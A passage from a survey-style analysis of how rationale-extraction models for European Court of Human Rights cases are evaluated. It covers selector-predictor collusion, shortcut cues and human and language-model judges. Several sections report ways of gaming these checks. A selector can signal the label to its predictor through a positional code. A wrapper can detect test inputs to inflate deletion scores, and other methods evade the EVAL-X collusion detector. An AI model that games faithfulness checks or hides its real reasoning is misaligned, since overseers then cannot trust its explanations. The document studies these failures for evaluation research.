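Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only which text the predictor used, not why the extractor chose that text or how the predictor got from it to the label. The extractor's choice matters because it is based on the full document, so the choice itself can contain information about the label.

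### Collusion between selector and predictor

A selector that processes the whole case may be able to predict the label itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this degeneration and gives a toy example with two labels. The selector keeps only the first word of a text when the label is 0 and only the last word when it is 1. The predictor is always right because it can identify which word it received, so the selection is short and sufficient even though it doesn't explain the label.

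The same trick works with paragraphs. Suppose the selector keeps paragraph 1 when it detects an Article 3 complaint and the last paragraph when it doesn't. The predictor learns to give Article 3 a probability of 0.95 if its input includes paragraph 1 and 0.05 otherwise. On the invented case, it gives 0.95 for both the full text and the rationale, and 0.05 for the complement. Sufficiency is 0 and comprehensiveness is 0.90, which are close to the best possible scores. They are correct in the narrow sense that the predictor does depend on paragraph 1. Running the predictor on full cases without an Article 3 complaint would expose this crude code, because those cases also have a first paragraph and would get 0.95.

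Such a code can emerge without being programmed, because training rewards any selection that leads the predictor to the right label, and a code can do this as well as real evidence. Yu and colleagues saw the problem most clearly in a version of their model that predicts the label first and gives it to the selector. On short reviews of a beer's appearance, this model's accuracy was 87.0% using only the selected words, almost the same as the 87.1% for full texts. But the selector had left behind nearly all of the evidence: a new classifier trained on the unselected words reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the selection was random.

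Their remedy is the complement penalty that Chalkidis and colleagues later adapted. It discourages a code because a code leaves the real evidence in the complement, the dropped words, where a second predictor can use it to find the label. With this penalty, accuracy fell to 73.6% from the dropped words but only slightly, to 85.3%, from the selected words. On longer reviews covering several aspects of a beer, the share of selected words that people had also marked rose from 68% to 86%.

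Collusion also occurs when models select whole sentences. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, trained models to choose one sentence from a beer or hotel review. They observed collusion in most cases, usually based on position. The selector eventually picked the first sentence for one label and any other sentence for the other. Leakage cannot explain this, because the predictor uses a vector computed only from the chosen sentence. The predictor presumably recognised opening sentences by their wording.

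This result is worrying for the ECtHR task because Plyler and Chi's network has a similar structure and court cases have recognisable openings, such as "The applicant was born in 1961 and lives in Split." A code is harder to develop with 40 labels, but a mask over 25 paragraphs has more than enough combinations for one. The ECtHR models select the same paragraphs as the lawyer well above chance, so they cannot be relying on a code alone.

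Plyler and Chi screened their models for this problem. They divided each review into ten equal parts and compared where the selected sentences fell for each label. If the shares for the two labels differed by more than 20% in any part, they rejected that version of the model. They applied the same rule to the first and second sentences. Anyone with the ECtHR masks could run a similar check for each article, although it would miss codes that don't depend on position.

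*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* argues that collusion can arise even with clean data, because the selector can create a false correlation that the original data don't contain. Suppose every review contains both a full stop and a comma, so neither reveals the label. If the selector happens to pick the full stop in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, the full stop becomes a good sign of a positive review in the text the predictor receives. The predictor learns this, and its success trains the selector to pick full stops in positive reviews even more often.

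To test how easily a predictor learns from meaningless text, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. The selections contained little real evidence, since a classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. However, the first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it may have just memorised fragments. The experiment shows how a predictor can wrongly reinforce a selector's choices during training, but it doesn't prove that the two would develop a code that works on new documents. Liu and colleagues' remedy is the attacker described earlier.

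Networks based on BERT seem especially prone to making correct predictions from poor selections. Yuan and Yu counted the beer reviews in which a model predicted the aroma label correctly but selected at most 20% of the words people had marked. BERT did this in 12.4% of the test reviews with selections that were at least half punctuation and function words, such as articles and prepositions. The figure rose to 47.7% when they lowered the threshold from half to 30%, but this is a weak test because ordinary English contains many function words. The older GRU network had the problem much less often.

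### Documents unlike the training data

The photograph experiment by Hooker and colleagues showed that deleting part of an input can make a classifier perform worse just because the result is unfamiliar. Zhao and Aletras add that a text classifier is unlikely to process a damaged sentence in the same way as the original. Even an accurate measurement of its response to the damaged sentence may therefore reveal little about its original prediction.

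In the invented case, removing the rationale {3, 5, 6, 9} lowers the probability of Article 3 from 0.90 to 0.70. Suppose that removing four of the other paragraphs, chosen at random, lowers it to 0.76 on average. Then 0.14 of the comprehensiveness score of 0.20 would come from removing a third of the case, and only 0.06 from removing those particular paragraphs. This random comparison takes little compute, but it doesn't solve the problem completely, because some deletions make a document look stranger than others.

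Removing whole paragraphs is probably less of a problem than removing single words, because a case without four of its paragraphs is still readable, while a review without its most important words is ungrammatical. ECtHR cases also vary so much in length that a shortened one isn't unusually short. However, the remaining paragraphs may not fit together. For example, one may describe an investigation into ill-treatment when every paragraph about the ill-treatment itself has been removed.

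Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, propose training the classifier on randomly masked copies of its documents as well as the originals. Documents with missing text then resemble its training data, so a fall in confidence is more likely to reflect lost evidence. Unlike the retraining method of Hooker and colleagues, this doesn't require a new classifier for every set of deletions.

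Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) object in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that the method of Hooker and colleagues tests a retrained model instead of the one that needed explaining. The objection also applies to masked training if a court already uses a classifier trained only on complete cases. But if the developers include masked cases from the start and the court uses the resulting classifier, the tests examine the model that the court uses.

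Masked training may also change what a classifier relies on. If paragraph 5 is missing from half of the copies of the invented case, training will strongly push the classifier to recognise the complaint from paragraph 6 as well. Removing either paragraph will then have less effect. The lower comprehensiveness score would accurately describe this classifier, but it would be a poor guide to one trained only on complete cases.

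### Inflating the scores

Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can greatly raise both deletion scores without changing any prediction or explanation that a user would see. The scores depend on three runs of the classifier, but users see only the result of the run on the full text, so the developer can change the outputs of the other two.

They put a wrapper around an existing classifier. Its main part is a detector, a second BERT network trained to recognise whether an input is a complete document, an explanation alone or a document with its explanation removed. For the last two kinds, it also identifies the label that the explanation was for. The wrapper then acts as follows:

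- If the document is complete, it returns the original classifier's output.
- If the input is an explanation alone, it returns a probability of 1 for the label.
- If the explanation is missing, it returns a probability of 0 for the label.

In the invented case, the classifier still gives the full text 0.90, and the rationale is still {3, 5, 6, 9}. But the classifier now gives the rationale alone 1 instead of 0.86, and the complement 0 instead of 0.70. Sufficiency improves from 0.04 to −0.10, and comprehensiveness rises from 0.20 to 0.90. These are the best possible scores for a classifier that gives the full text 0.90.

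The next table shows comprehensiveness on the film reviews, where each explanation consisted of the top 10% of words. The classifier's F1 was 92.4 with and without the wrapper.

| Explanation | Original classifier | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored far higher than any real method did without it. Hsia and colleagues report the same figures for random words on the film reviews and on BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error. The conclusion would hold whichever dataset the figures belong to, because no method scored above 0.38 on the film reviews or 0.09 on BoolQ without the wrapper.

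Sufficiency improved much less on the film reviews, by an average of 0.05. The original classifier was already about 86% confident when it read only the explanation, so there was little room for improvement. It was also 78% confident when it read everything except the explanation, which left plenty of room to raise comprehensiveness.

The wrapper works because incomplete documents look different from complete ones. Hsia and colleagues tested only the removal of words, and the removal of whole paragraphs might be harder to detect. But a missing opening paragraph or a gap in the paragraph numbers could reveal that a court case has been shortened.

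A developer could also inflate the scores by accident if the complement penalty taught a model to be unsure whenever it received a complement. The ECtHR results show no sign of this, since both models trained with the penalty had lower comprehensiveness than the one trained with only a sparsity penalty. Such inflation also could not explain the best model's agreement with the lawyer, which depends only on which paragraphs the model selects.

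### EVAL-X and its weaknesses

Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X in 2021 to detect collusion without testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. According to Hsia and colleagues, it uses a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked documents and their correct labels. The evaluator then predicts the label from the explanation alone. It wasn't trained with the selector, so it shouldn't have learned any code the selector uses. Given only the paragraph about the electrician, it would have no basis for predicting Article 3. A large drop in accuracy from the original model to the evaluator is therefore a warning sign of collusion.

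Hsia and colleagues found two methods that evade this test on the film reviews. They counted a drop of more than 10% as detection. Both methods start from the classifier's predicted label and choose words without examining how the classifier reached that label.

The first method picks the words in a review that are most typical of the predicted label, based on how often they occur with each label in the training data. With ten words per review, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier, so the method narrowly went undetected. With 100 words, the evaluator's accuracy was 92.4%.

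The second method searches for a word that makes the evaluator predict the desired label. If the developer has a copy of the evaluator, one word is enough to pass the test. For the case where the developer has no copy, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations and chose words by majority vote, which passed the accuracy test only with 50 words or more.

The second method is a cheat, but the first is less damaging to EVAL-X than it may seem. A word that is much more common in negative reviews than in positive ones is often good evidence that a review is negative, so EVAL-X may be right to accept it as support for the label, even though the word explains nothing about the classifier. Hsia and colleagues note that EVAL-X aims more to justify the label than to explain the model. A high score is therefore not proof of faithfulness.

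### Whether the scores can still rank methods

A score that can be gamed may still be useful for comparing methods that weren't designed to game it, which is often all researchers need. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) tests this using diagnosticity, the probability that a score ranks the more faithful of two explanations of the same prediction above the other.

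Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so the study compared explanations from real methods with random ones. The real methods were LIME, two gradient-based methods and word omission, which scores each word by how much the prediction changes without it. The study drew 8,000 pairs for each of the six combinations of dataset and classifier, using three datasets and two classifiers. The table gives the average percentage of pairs in which the real explanation scored better on each metric.

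| Score | BERT | CNN (an older network) |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Share of words to delete before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 |

The last score does so badly mainly because deleting one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs are tied. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the highest averages of the six scores tested, and they needed only five extra runs of the classifier per document. Two other scores came fairly close but needed an average of 87 extra runs.

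At about 75%, these scores are unreliable for a single document, because they fail to rate the real explanation higher about a quarter of the time. They are much more reliable when averaged over many documents. If the real method scores better in 75% of documents, and the documents are independent, it will score better on a majority of 50 documents more than 99.9% of the time.

This is reasonable support for using deletion scores to filter out methods that are no better than random. But being better than random is a low standard, and the test somewhat favours deletion scores because about a third of the real explanations came from LIME or word omission, which choose words in nearly the way that comprehensiveness scores them.

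This may partly explain why Zhao and Aletras found figures below 40% in the same kind of test. They tested only attention and gradient-based methods, none of which works by deletion. They also used different datasets and a version of the scores more prone to ties. Together, the two studies suggest that how well deletion scores identify a real method depends a good deal on the method and on details of the calculation.

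Beating random explanations also doesn't show that the scores can rank two real methods. Chan and colleagues compare four explanations for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well." LIME's explanation ranks last on sufficiency but first on the share of words that must be deleted to change the label. They suggest testing the scores on simple models, such as linear regression, whose workings are known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to written explanations by editing the models. A deliberate edit gives researchers better grounds for judging which explanation is faithful than a comparison with random words does.

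Diagnosticity tests also compare explanations of the same classifier, whereas the ECtHR results compare five separately trained models. Removing paragraphs from a case may affect each model's predictions differently, regardless of how good its selections are. The best model's lead in comprehensiveness could therefore reflect this difference. Testing each model with random selections of the same length would help show whether it does.

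## Whether experts accept the selected passages as reasons

Suppose one model selects paragraphs 5 and 6 of the invented case, the accusation of a beating and the doctor's record of the injuries. Another selects paragraphs 3 and 9, the clean custody record and the prosecutor's decision to close the complaint. All four paragraphs are in the lawyer's reference rationale, so both models have an F1 of 0.67. But a lawyer would probably accept 5 and 6 as grounds for an Article 3 complaint, while 3 and 9 by themselves don't mention ill-treatment. Overlap scores don't measure this difference, so several studies have asked people to judge selections directly.

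The 2021 ECtHR results leave the same uncertainty. The lawyer faulted the models for relying on medical examinations and appeals to higher courts, but also thought part of a rationale could justify an allegation. He did not rate the selections individually, so his comments don't show how many low scores came from selections he would have accepted.

### Cues that predict the label without justifying it

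Santosh and colleagues found that ECtHR classifiers rely partly on features of the text that have nothing to do with the merits of a complaint. The clearest examples come from a dataset released in 2019 for predicting whether the Court found any violation. An ordinary classifier reached a macro-F1 of 81.2, but when they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51.2, about what guessing would achieve.

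A low first paragraph number was a good sign of a non-violation because of how the Court lays out its documents. A full judgment has a section on procedure before the facts, which takes up the first few paragraph numbers. The dataset contains only the facts, so its text for a full judgment typically starts around paragraph 6. But most of the cases labelled as non-violations are the inadmissible complaints mentioned earlier, and the facts in those decisions start at or near paragraph 1.

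The word "represented" also indicated whether the facts came from an inadmissibility decision or a full judgment. Inadmissibility decisions open the facts with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, which full judgments put in the procedure section. As a result, the word appears in 68% of the non-violations and 17% of the violations. Adding it to the facts of a case with a violation could flip a trained network's prediction.

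The length of the facts was another cue, since they averaged 35 sentences in non-violation cases and 55 in violation cases. The respondent state, which is the country the complaint is against, also helps to predict the outcome because applicants bring some kinds of complaint mainly against a few governments, though no judge should decide a case on that basis. Reading a model's selections may not reveal that it relies on such a cue. The researchers who built the 2021 benchmark checked their model's selections for demographic bias and found none, but they acknowledged that the paragraph vectors could still contain this kind of information.

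To find misleading words, Santosh and colleagues used decision trees, which predict a label through a series of yes/no tests, here on whether the facts contain particular words. Each tree was limited to three tests in a row, so it had to use highly predictive words. The researchers noted these words, removed them from the data and trained new trees. On the 2019 dataset, the trees' performance dropped steeply after five rounds. It barely dropped when the task was to predict which articles the applicant had invoked, because other words about police or court proceedings could always replace the removed ones.

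An expert on the Court then sorted the words, counting a word as legally relevant if a lawyer could use it on its own in legal reasoning. For the 2019 dataset she rejected "represented", "lawyer", "practising" and "national", which seems uncontroversial. Her rejections for the allegation task are more debatable, because they include "detained" and "investigation" alongside "born" and "adjourned". Detention is what Article 5 complaints are about, and in the invented case the prosecutor's failure to investigate properly is part of the evidence for Article 3. A word can mean little on its own and still occur mostly in paragraphs that a lawyer would cite. Sorting a list of words takes much less time than marking paragraphs in hundreds of cases, but another expert might sort them differently, as Santosh and colleagues acknowledge.

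### Training a classifier to ignore the cues

Paragraph numbers are easy to delete, but a case's length and respondent state are not. For these, and for the rejected words, Santosh and colleagues used adversarial training. They added a small network, called a discriminator, that tries to guess the respondent state from the vector the classifier's encoder produces for the whole case. Other discriminators guess the length and which of the rejected words occur. Each one learns to guess as well as it can, while the encoder learns to make the guesses fail without losing what it needs to predict the label:

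encoder's loss = classification loss − λ × discriminator's loss

Suppose the classification loss is 0.50, the discriminator's loss is 1.0 and λ is 0.1, so the encoder's loss is 0.40. If the encoder removes most traces of the country, the discriminator's loss might rise to 2.0. Even if the classification loss also rises to 0.55, the encoder's loss falls to 0.35, so training pushes the encoder towards this change.

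The next table uses R-precision to show how well the classifiers' highest-scoring paragraphs matched those an expert marked. For the 2019 dataset, the expert who sorted the words marked paragraphs in 25 development and 25 test cases. The other three tasks use the 50 gold rationales from the 2021 benchmark. The p-values compare the classifier trained against all the cues with one for which the researchers only deleted the paragraph numbers.

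| Task | Random ranking | Ordinary classifier | Paragraph numbers deleted | Trained against all cues | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation (2019 data), development | 38.7 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 44.4 | 0.164 |
| Any violation (2019 data), test | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 | 0.013 |
| Articles alleged | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 | 0.031 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 | 0.008 |
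| Articles violated, given the allegations | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 | 0.071 |

On the 2019 data, the ordinary classifier chose paragraphs hardly better than chance, despite its macro-F1 of 81.2. Removing the cues improved the match with the lawyer's choices on every task by 3.6 to 5.9 points, a small gain of about half a paragraph in a case where the lawyer marked nine. Removing them changed the main F1 score for labels by at most 1.3 points on any task. The ordinary classifiers therefore didn't need the cues to be accurate, and used them only because they were available.

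Santosh and colleagues also asked their expert to rate, from −2 to 2, the words highlighted in 40 cases by two classifiers, the one without paragraph numbers and the one trained against all the cues. Her average rating for sufficiency rose from 0.15 for the first to 0.55 for the second, and for freedom from irrelevant words from 0.48 to 0.63. The second classifier highlighted longer runs of text, while the first tended to pick out single words. The same expert had decided which words the second classifier should ignore, so her ratings partly measure whether its highlights agreed with her own view. The gains on the 2021 gold rationales are better evidence because a different lawyer marked those.

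Every score in the table is still below 50. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers were now relying on other irrelevant cues, and they expect these to be harder to recognise, perhaps even for lawyers.

### Extracted passages before a legal expert

Namazov and colleagues asked a legal expert to judge extracted passages directly. They first trained a classifier based on LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict from the facts whether the Court found a violation. Their data contained 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The classifier had an F1 of 0.77, with 0.76 on Article 6 cases and 0.83 on Article 8 cases, which concern the right to respect for private and family life.

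They then extracted passages with two post-hoc methods, MaRC and ISR (instance-specific rationale extraction). MaRC, Brinner and Zarrieß's method, searches for the best mask. ISR, which Chrysostomou and Aletras introduced in 2022, tries several ways of scoring words, including attention, LIME and integrated gradients, together with several passage lengths. For each document, it keeps the combination that most affects the classifier's output. The original version returns one rationale per text, so Namazov and colleagues adapted it to return many passages, each an unbroken run of at least five tokens.

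The table gives automatic scores for both methods and some of the simpler ones. The normalized scores use an empty input as the baseline. The F1 columns show how well the classifier predicted the correct labels from the passages alone and from the text without them. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

| Method | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | F1, passages only | F1, passages removed |
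|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC leads clearly on both normalized scores. This is not very surprising, because its search for a mask optimizes nearly what these scores measure.

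The methods rank differently in the F1 columns. With only the words that attention ranked highest, the classifier's F1 was 0.73, almost as good as with the full text. Yet attention's normalized sufficiency was no better than random. This can happen because the label depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability falls. Suppose the classifier gives a violation a probability of 0.95 on the full text, 0.60 on the selected passages and 0.50 on an empty input. The passages produce the same label as the full text, but their normalized sufficiency is only 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.22. LIME has the best F1 in the last column, but its normalized comprehensiveness is almost the same as that of random scores. Someone choosing a method for a court could therefore justify MaRC, attention or LIME, depending on which column they used.

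For the expert study, Namazov and colleagues chose five cases with a violation of Article 6 and five with a violation of Article 8. One legal expert read the facts and marked the text that supported finding a violation. An evaluator, also a legal expert, then assessed 30 sets of passages, one from the expert, one from MaRC and one from ISR for each case. The evaluator saw only the passages and judged whether they supported the conclusion that a violation occurred and whether they were sufficient to reach it. Four legal experts had developed the instructions over twelve pilot cases.

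Seven of MaRC's ten rationales failed on both questions, as did nine of ISR's ten. Namazov and colleagues describe the human rationales as far more sufficient, although they were shorter than MaRC's. Over the ten cases, the expert marked 91 passages (3,959 tokens), while MaRC extracted 168 (5,183 tokens).

### Fragments, and what the verdict covers

The evaluator rejected the passages mainly because they were hard to understand. Many were sentence fragments without a subject or verb, such as "non-enforcement (section 74)", or strings of numbers cut from dates and references. The evaluator wrote of ISR's passages from *Malayevy v. Russia*: "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all."

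Other MaRC passages had relevant content but started or ended in the wrong places. In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, a father in Spain tried to have his children returned after their mother took them to Hungary. The expert marked full sentences about the family's life in Spain, the father's application in February 2017 and the court orders that followed. MaRC's passages cover several of the same events, but one starts at "ibiza alone" and another breaks off after "an application for the return of". Extending each fragment to its whole paragraph would have captured much of what the expert marked. The 2021 ECtHR model avoids this problem because it selects whole paragraphs, so the evaluator's verdict on MaRC is little guide to how a lawyer would judge that model's selections.

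Less demanding readers may accept fragments as reasons. In *Towards Detecting Harmful Agendas in News Articles* (2023), the FRESH method of Jain and colleagues selected scattered words from news articles, while people had marked one to three sentences. The selected words overlapped little with the human rationales but seemed meaningful on manual inspection. One selection contained nearly all the major keywords of the human rationale, though not as a continuous passage. Keywords may be enough to convey what an article is about, but a legal conclusion depends on who did what and when.

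The evaluator also had to meet a higher standard than the one in the 2021 benchmark. A rationale can be enough to support an allegation but not a ruling. Paragraphs 3, 5, 6 and 9 of the invented case would prompt a lawyer to allege a violation of Article 3, but the same lawyer might want to know the government's explanation before concluding that there was one.

Ten cases are also very few. If they were a random sample, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 35% to 93%, and the two-case difference between MaRC and ISR could easily be due to chance. The study had only one evaluator, and experts often disagree about evidence, as Xu and colleagues found. The examples in the paper suggest that the evaluator could tell which passages came from a program, because these were in lower case with odd spacing, while the expert's were ordinary text.

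The earlier trial with snippets from five other cases makes it less likely that the evaluator was just unusually harsh. Its experts found, by majority vote, that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported a violation. Namazov and colleagues later dropped this test because a single passage usually reveals very little about the outcome.

### Language models as judges of rationales

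Namazov and colleagues put the cost of their expert judgements at thousands of euros, so they tested whether language models could replace the evaluator. They gave three small models, Llama-3.1 (8B), Mistral-7B and the legal model SaulLM-7B, the same two questions about the same 30 sets of passages. They tested each model first without examples, then with the evaluator's verdicts on the four other cases about the same article.

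Agreement with the evaluator was highest for Llama on whether the passages were sufficient, with a kappa of 0.29. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be fairly good or no better than chance. On whether the passages supported a violation, SaulLM had the highest kappa, at 0.23. Mistral's kappa was close to zero or negative. Agreement between the models was also poor, mostly below 0.25.

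Larger models may be more consistent. An appendix to the same paper gives results for versions of Llama, Mixtral and Gemma with tens of billions of parameters. When the prompts included examples, Mixtral and Gemma agreed on sufficiency with a kappa of up to 0.87. Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

All of these models are far weaker than those available in late 2026. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports how GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, judged written reasons for whether an image is persuasive. The model accepted 247 rationales, and a majority of human annotators also accepted 238 of them. The model was stricter, rejecting 33 rationales that the majority accepted. Each judgement cost about $0.017, compared with an estimated $0.60 for three human annotators. These results are encouraging for a first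 screening, but judging whether a reason fits an image is a different skill from judging whether facts support a legal conclusion.

Ranking methods by average score is easier than judging each rationale correctly. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) compares three rationale methods on 100 film reviews, using ratings from people and from ChatGPT. Both sets of ratings put the methods in the same order for usefulness and completeness, but ChatGPT's reversed the bottom two for fluency. The average usefulness scores were 3.90, 3.82 and 3.69 from people, and 4.06, 3.86 and 3.80 from ChatGPT. A language model could therefore help a developer choose between methods even if it is a poor judge of the rationale for one applicant's case.

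### Readers who compare rationales

People often find it easier to compare two rationales than to rate one by itself. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, used such comparisons to test whether training on human rationales improves a model's own rationales. They trained two versions of a film-review classifier that gives each sentence a weight. One learned its weights from sentences that people had marked, and the other from the labels alone.

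Crowd workers saw two copies of the same review, each with a different model's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted, and judged which highlights better supported the label. They preferred the highlights from the model trained on human rationales for 43% of the 166 reviews and those from the model trained only on labels for 20%, and judged the two equal for 36%. In a separate comparison, they preferred the label-only model's highlights to random sentences for 57% of the reviews and the random sentences for 16%.

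The label-only version often highlighted sentences about the plot, which reveal little about the reviewer's opinion. The two versions had similar accuracy, at 90.0% and 88.5%, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed this difference. Neither version could win by selecting more text, because each copy had the same number of highlighted sentences. The comparison needed no reference rationale, so neither version lost credit for choosing a good sentence that an annotator had left unmarked.

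Strout and colleagues used only reviews that both versions had classified correctly. When they looked at misclassified reviews, they noticed that the version trained on human rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label, while the other version more often highlighted evidence for the correct one. They had too few examples to be sure, but the pattern matters because users can catch a mistake more easily when they see evidence for the correct label than when they see a convincing case for the wrong one.

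Experts can also rate explanations that differ too much from the reference for overlap to be a useful measure. *Vichara*, the system for Indian appeals, writes structured explanations instead of selecting passages, so measuring overlap would penalise it for its format. Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four language models, partly on how useful they would be in legal work.

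### Readers who guess the label or make a decision

A rationale can look convincing and still mislead people about what the model predicted. *UNIREX* (2021) tests for this by showing people a sentence from a film review with some words highlighted and asking which label the model most likely chose. The study used 50 sentences and five annotators, and every method highlighted the same number of words as people had marked.

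One model, A2R+P, had high overlap with the human rationales, but people guessed its label correctly only 41% of the time. It often predicted the wrong label while highlighting words that supported the right one. In the invented case, a classifier would be doing the same if it rejected the Article 3 label while selecting paragraphs 3, 5, 6 and 9. The overlap would be perfect, but the selection would mislead a lawyer about the prediction. When people also saw the prediction and rated how well the highlights matched it, A2R+P scored 2.97 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for the human rationales.

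Asking people to guess the label also has problems. People who saw no highlights identified the correct label 92% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw the human rationales. The highlights may have distracted them from the rest of the sentence. Agreement between the annotators was also low, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.25. Jain and colleagues used a stricter test, in which people predict the label from the rationale alone. This is closer to what the evaluator of the ECtHR passages did, but researchers can check the answers.

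None of these tests shows whether a rationale helps anyone make a better decision. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, define usefulness as what an explanation adds to the prediction alone when someone has to make a decision. In their example, a person may find an explanation of why a claim is misleading both plausible and faithful, but still share the claim on social media. They also note that tests of usefulness rarely become benchmarks because every new system needs a new round of human testing, whereas a reference rationale can be reused with almost no effort.

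In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of decisions in AI-supported fact-checking, about two-thirds of the participants opened every document offered as evidence, and almost all opened at least one for each claim. With this evidence available, adding a written explanation did not necessarily make people accept incorrect advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that people relied less on the system's advice and were more confident when they used the evidence. Relying less on advice helps only when the advice is wrong, and the people who used the evidence may already have been more careful.

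*HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a language model highlights the facts it uses to answer a question. With the highlights, people checked answers about 15 seconds faster, but they were also more inclined to believe an answer was right, which helps when it is correct and does harm when it isn't. An overlap score would not detect this effect because it depends partly on how people respond to the highlights.

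There is less evidence for legal predictions. Santosh and colleagues cite a small 2021 study by Branting and colleagues, in which users did not find a case-prediction system's highlights useful when making their own predictions. A similar test with the ECtHR benchmark could ask lawyers to identify the articles an applicant should invoke, with and without the selected paragraphs highlighted, and compare their accuracy and speed. The test would need to include cases where the model's label is wrong, because a convincing selection could do the most damage in those cases.

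## Language models that quote their own evidence

A developer can prompt a general language model for both a label and a rationale. For the invented case of the police beating, the prompt would contain the twelve paragraphs, the list of articles, and a request to choose the articles the applicant could invoke and quote the facts that support each choice. Nobody has to train a selector, set a sparsity target or mark any paragraphs.

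A language model reads the whole case, with no mask, before it writes anything, so its label may depend on the appendicitis in paragraph 12 even if it quotes only paragraphs 5 and 6. It may also write the quotations after the label, when the answer is already settled. Because it produces quotations word by word instead of pointing to places in the document, they may not match the source.

A model can find good support for an answer it did not work out. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) gave the 2024 open model Qwen2.5-32B a text, a statement and the correct label for how the two relate, and asked only for the parts of the text that supported the label. The parts it picked had an intersection over union of 69% with manually marked spans. Popovič and Färber were making training data, and they supplied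 the label because finding support for a known answer is easier than finding the answer. The result also means that a convincing quotation is poor evidence that the quoted text led to the label.

When a model quotes its evidence before giving a label, the quotations can influence the label, although the model can still use the rest of the document. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) compared quoting first with labeling first in GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. On claims about scientific abstracts, GPT-4 was right 87.0% of the time when it gave the label first and 83.3% when it quoted first. The order did not significantly affect Gemini's accuracy.

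### From a prompt to a score

In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested several models on ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs each contract with the same 17 statements. For each statement, the model decides whether the contract supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. People marked the evidence for the first two answers.

The prompt contains the whole contract and one statement. The model must choose one of the three labels and give verbatim quotations that are as short as possible but still understandable by themselves. If the answer is "not mentioned", the list of quotations should be empty. The model may reason in writing first, then returns JSON, a standard format for structured data, with fields for the label, a short explanation, a confidence score and the quotations.

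A program then searches the contract for each quotation, trying a looser rule whenever a stricter one fails. The table shows how these rules apply to paragraph 6 of the invented case, which reads, "On his release the next morning a hospital doctor recorded two broken ribs and bruising across his back."

| Quotation | Result |
|---|---|
| a hospital doctor recorded two broken ribs | Exact match |
| a hospital doctor recorded: two broken ribs | Match after ignoring spacing and punctuation |
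| the hospital doctor recorded two broken ribs and bruising on the back | Match, because at least 60% of the content words lie in one unbroken stretch of the source |
| medical evidence confirmed the beating | No match |

The loosest rule allows small errors, but it can also accept a serious one. It would accept "On his release the next morning a hospital doctor recorded no broken ribs", because most of the content words come before the mistake.

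Suppose the reference paragraphs are 3, 5, 6 and 9, and the model quotes one passage from paragraph 5, one from paragraph 6 and one that the program can't find in the document. Nayakanti and colleagues count the quotation that can't be found as a false positive, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57. Ignoring that quotation would raise F1 to 0.67. Some researchers instead leave out the whole document, which raises the score of a model whose quotations fail mainly on hard cases. If the model quotes nothing, it adds no false positives, but every reference paragraph counts as missed.

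A benchmark with numbered paragraphs can avoid most of the problems with quotes by asking the model for paragraph numbers instead. The scoring program then doesn't need to match text, and if the model writes 7 instead of 6, that counts as an ordinary selection error. However, readers can no longer see which words in a long paragraph the model would have quoted.

### Quotations that do not match

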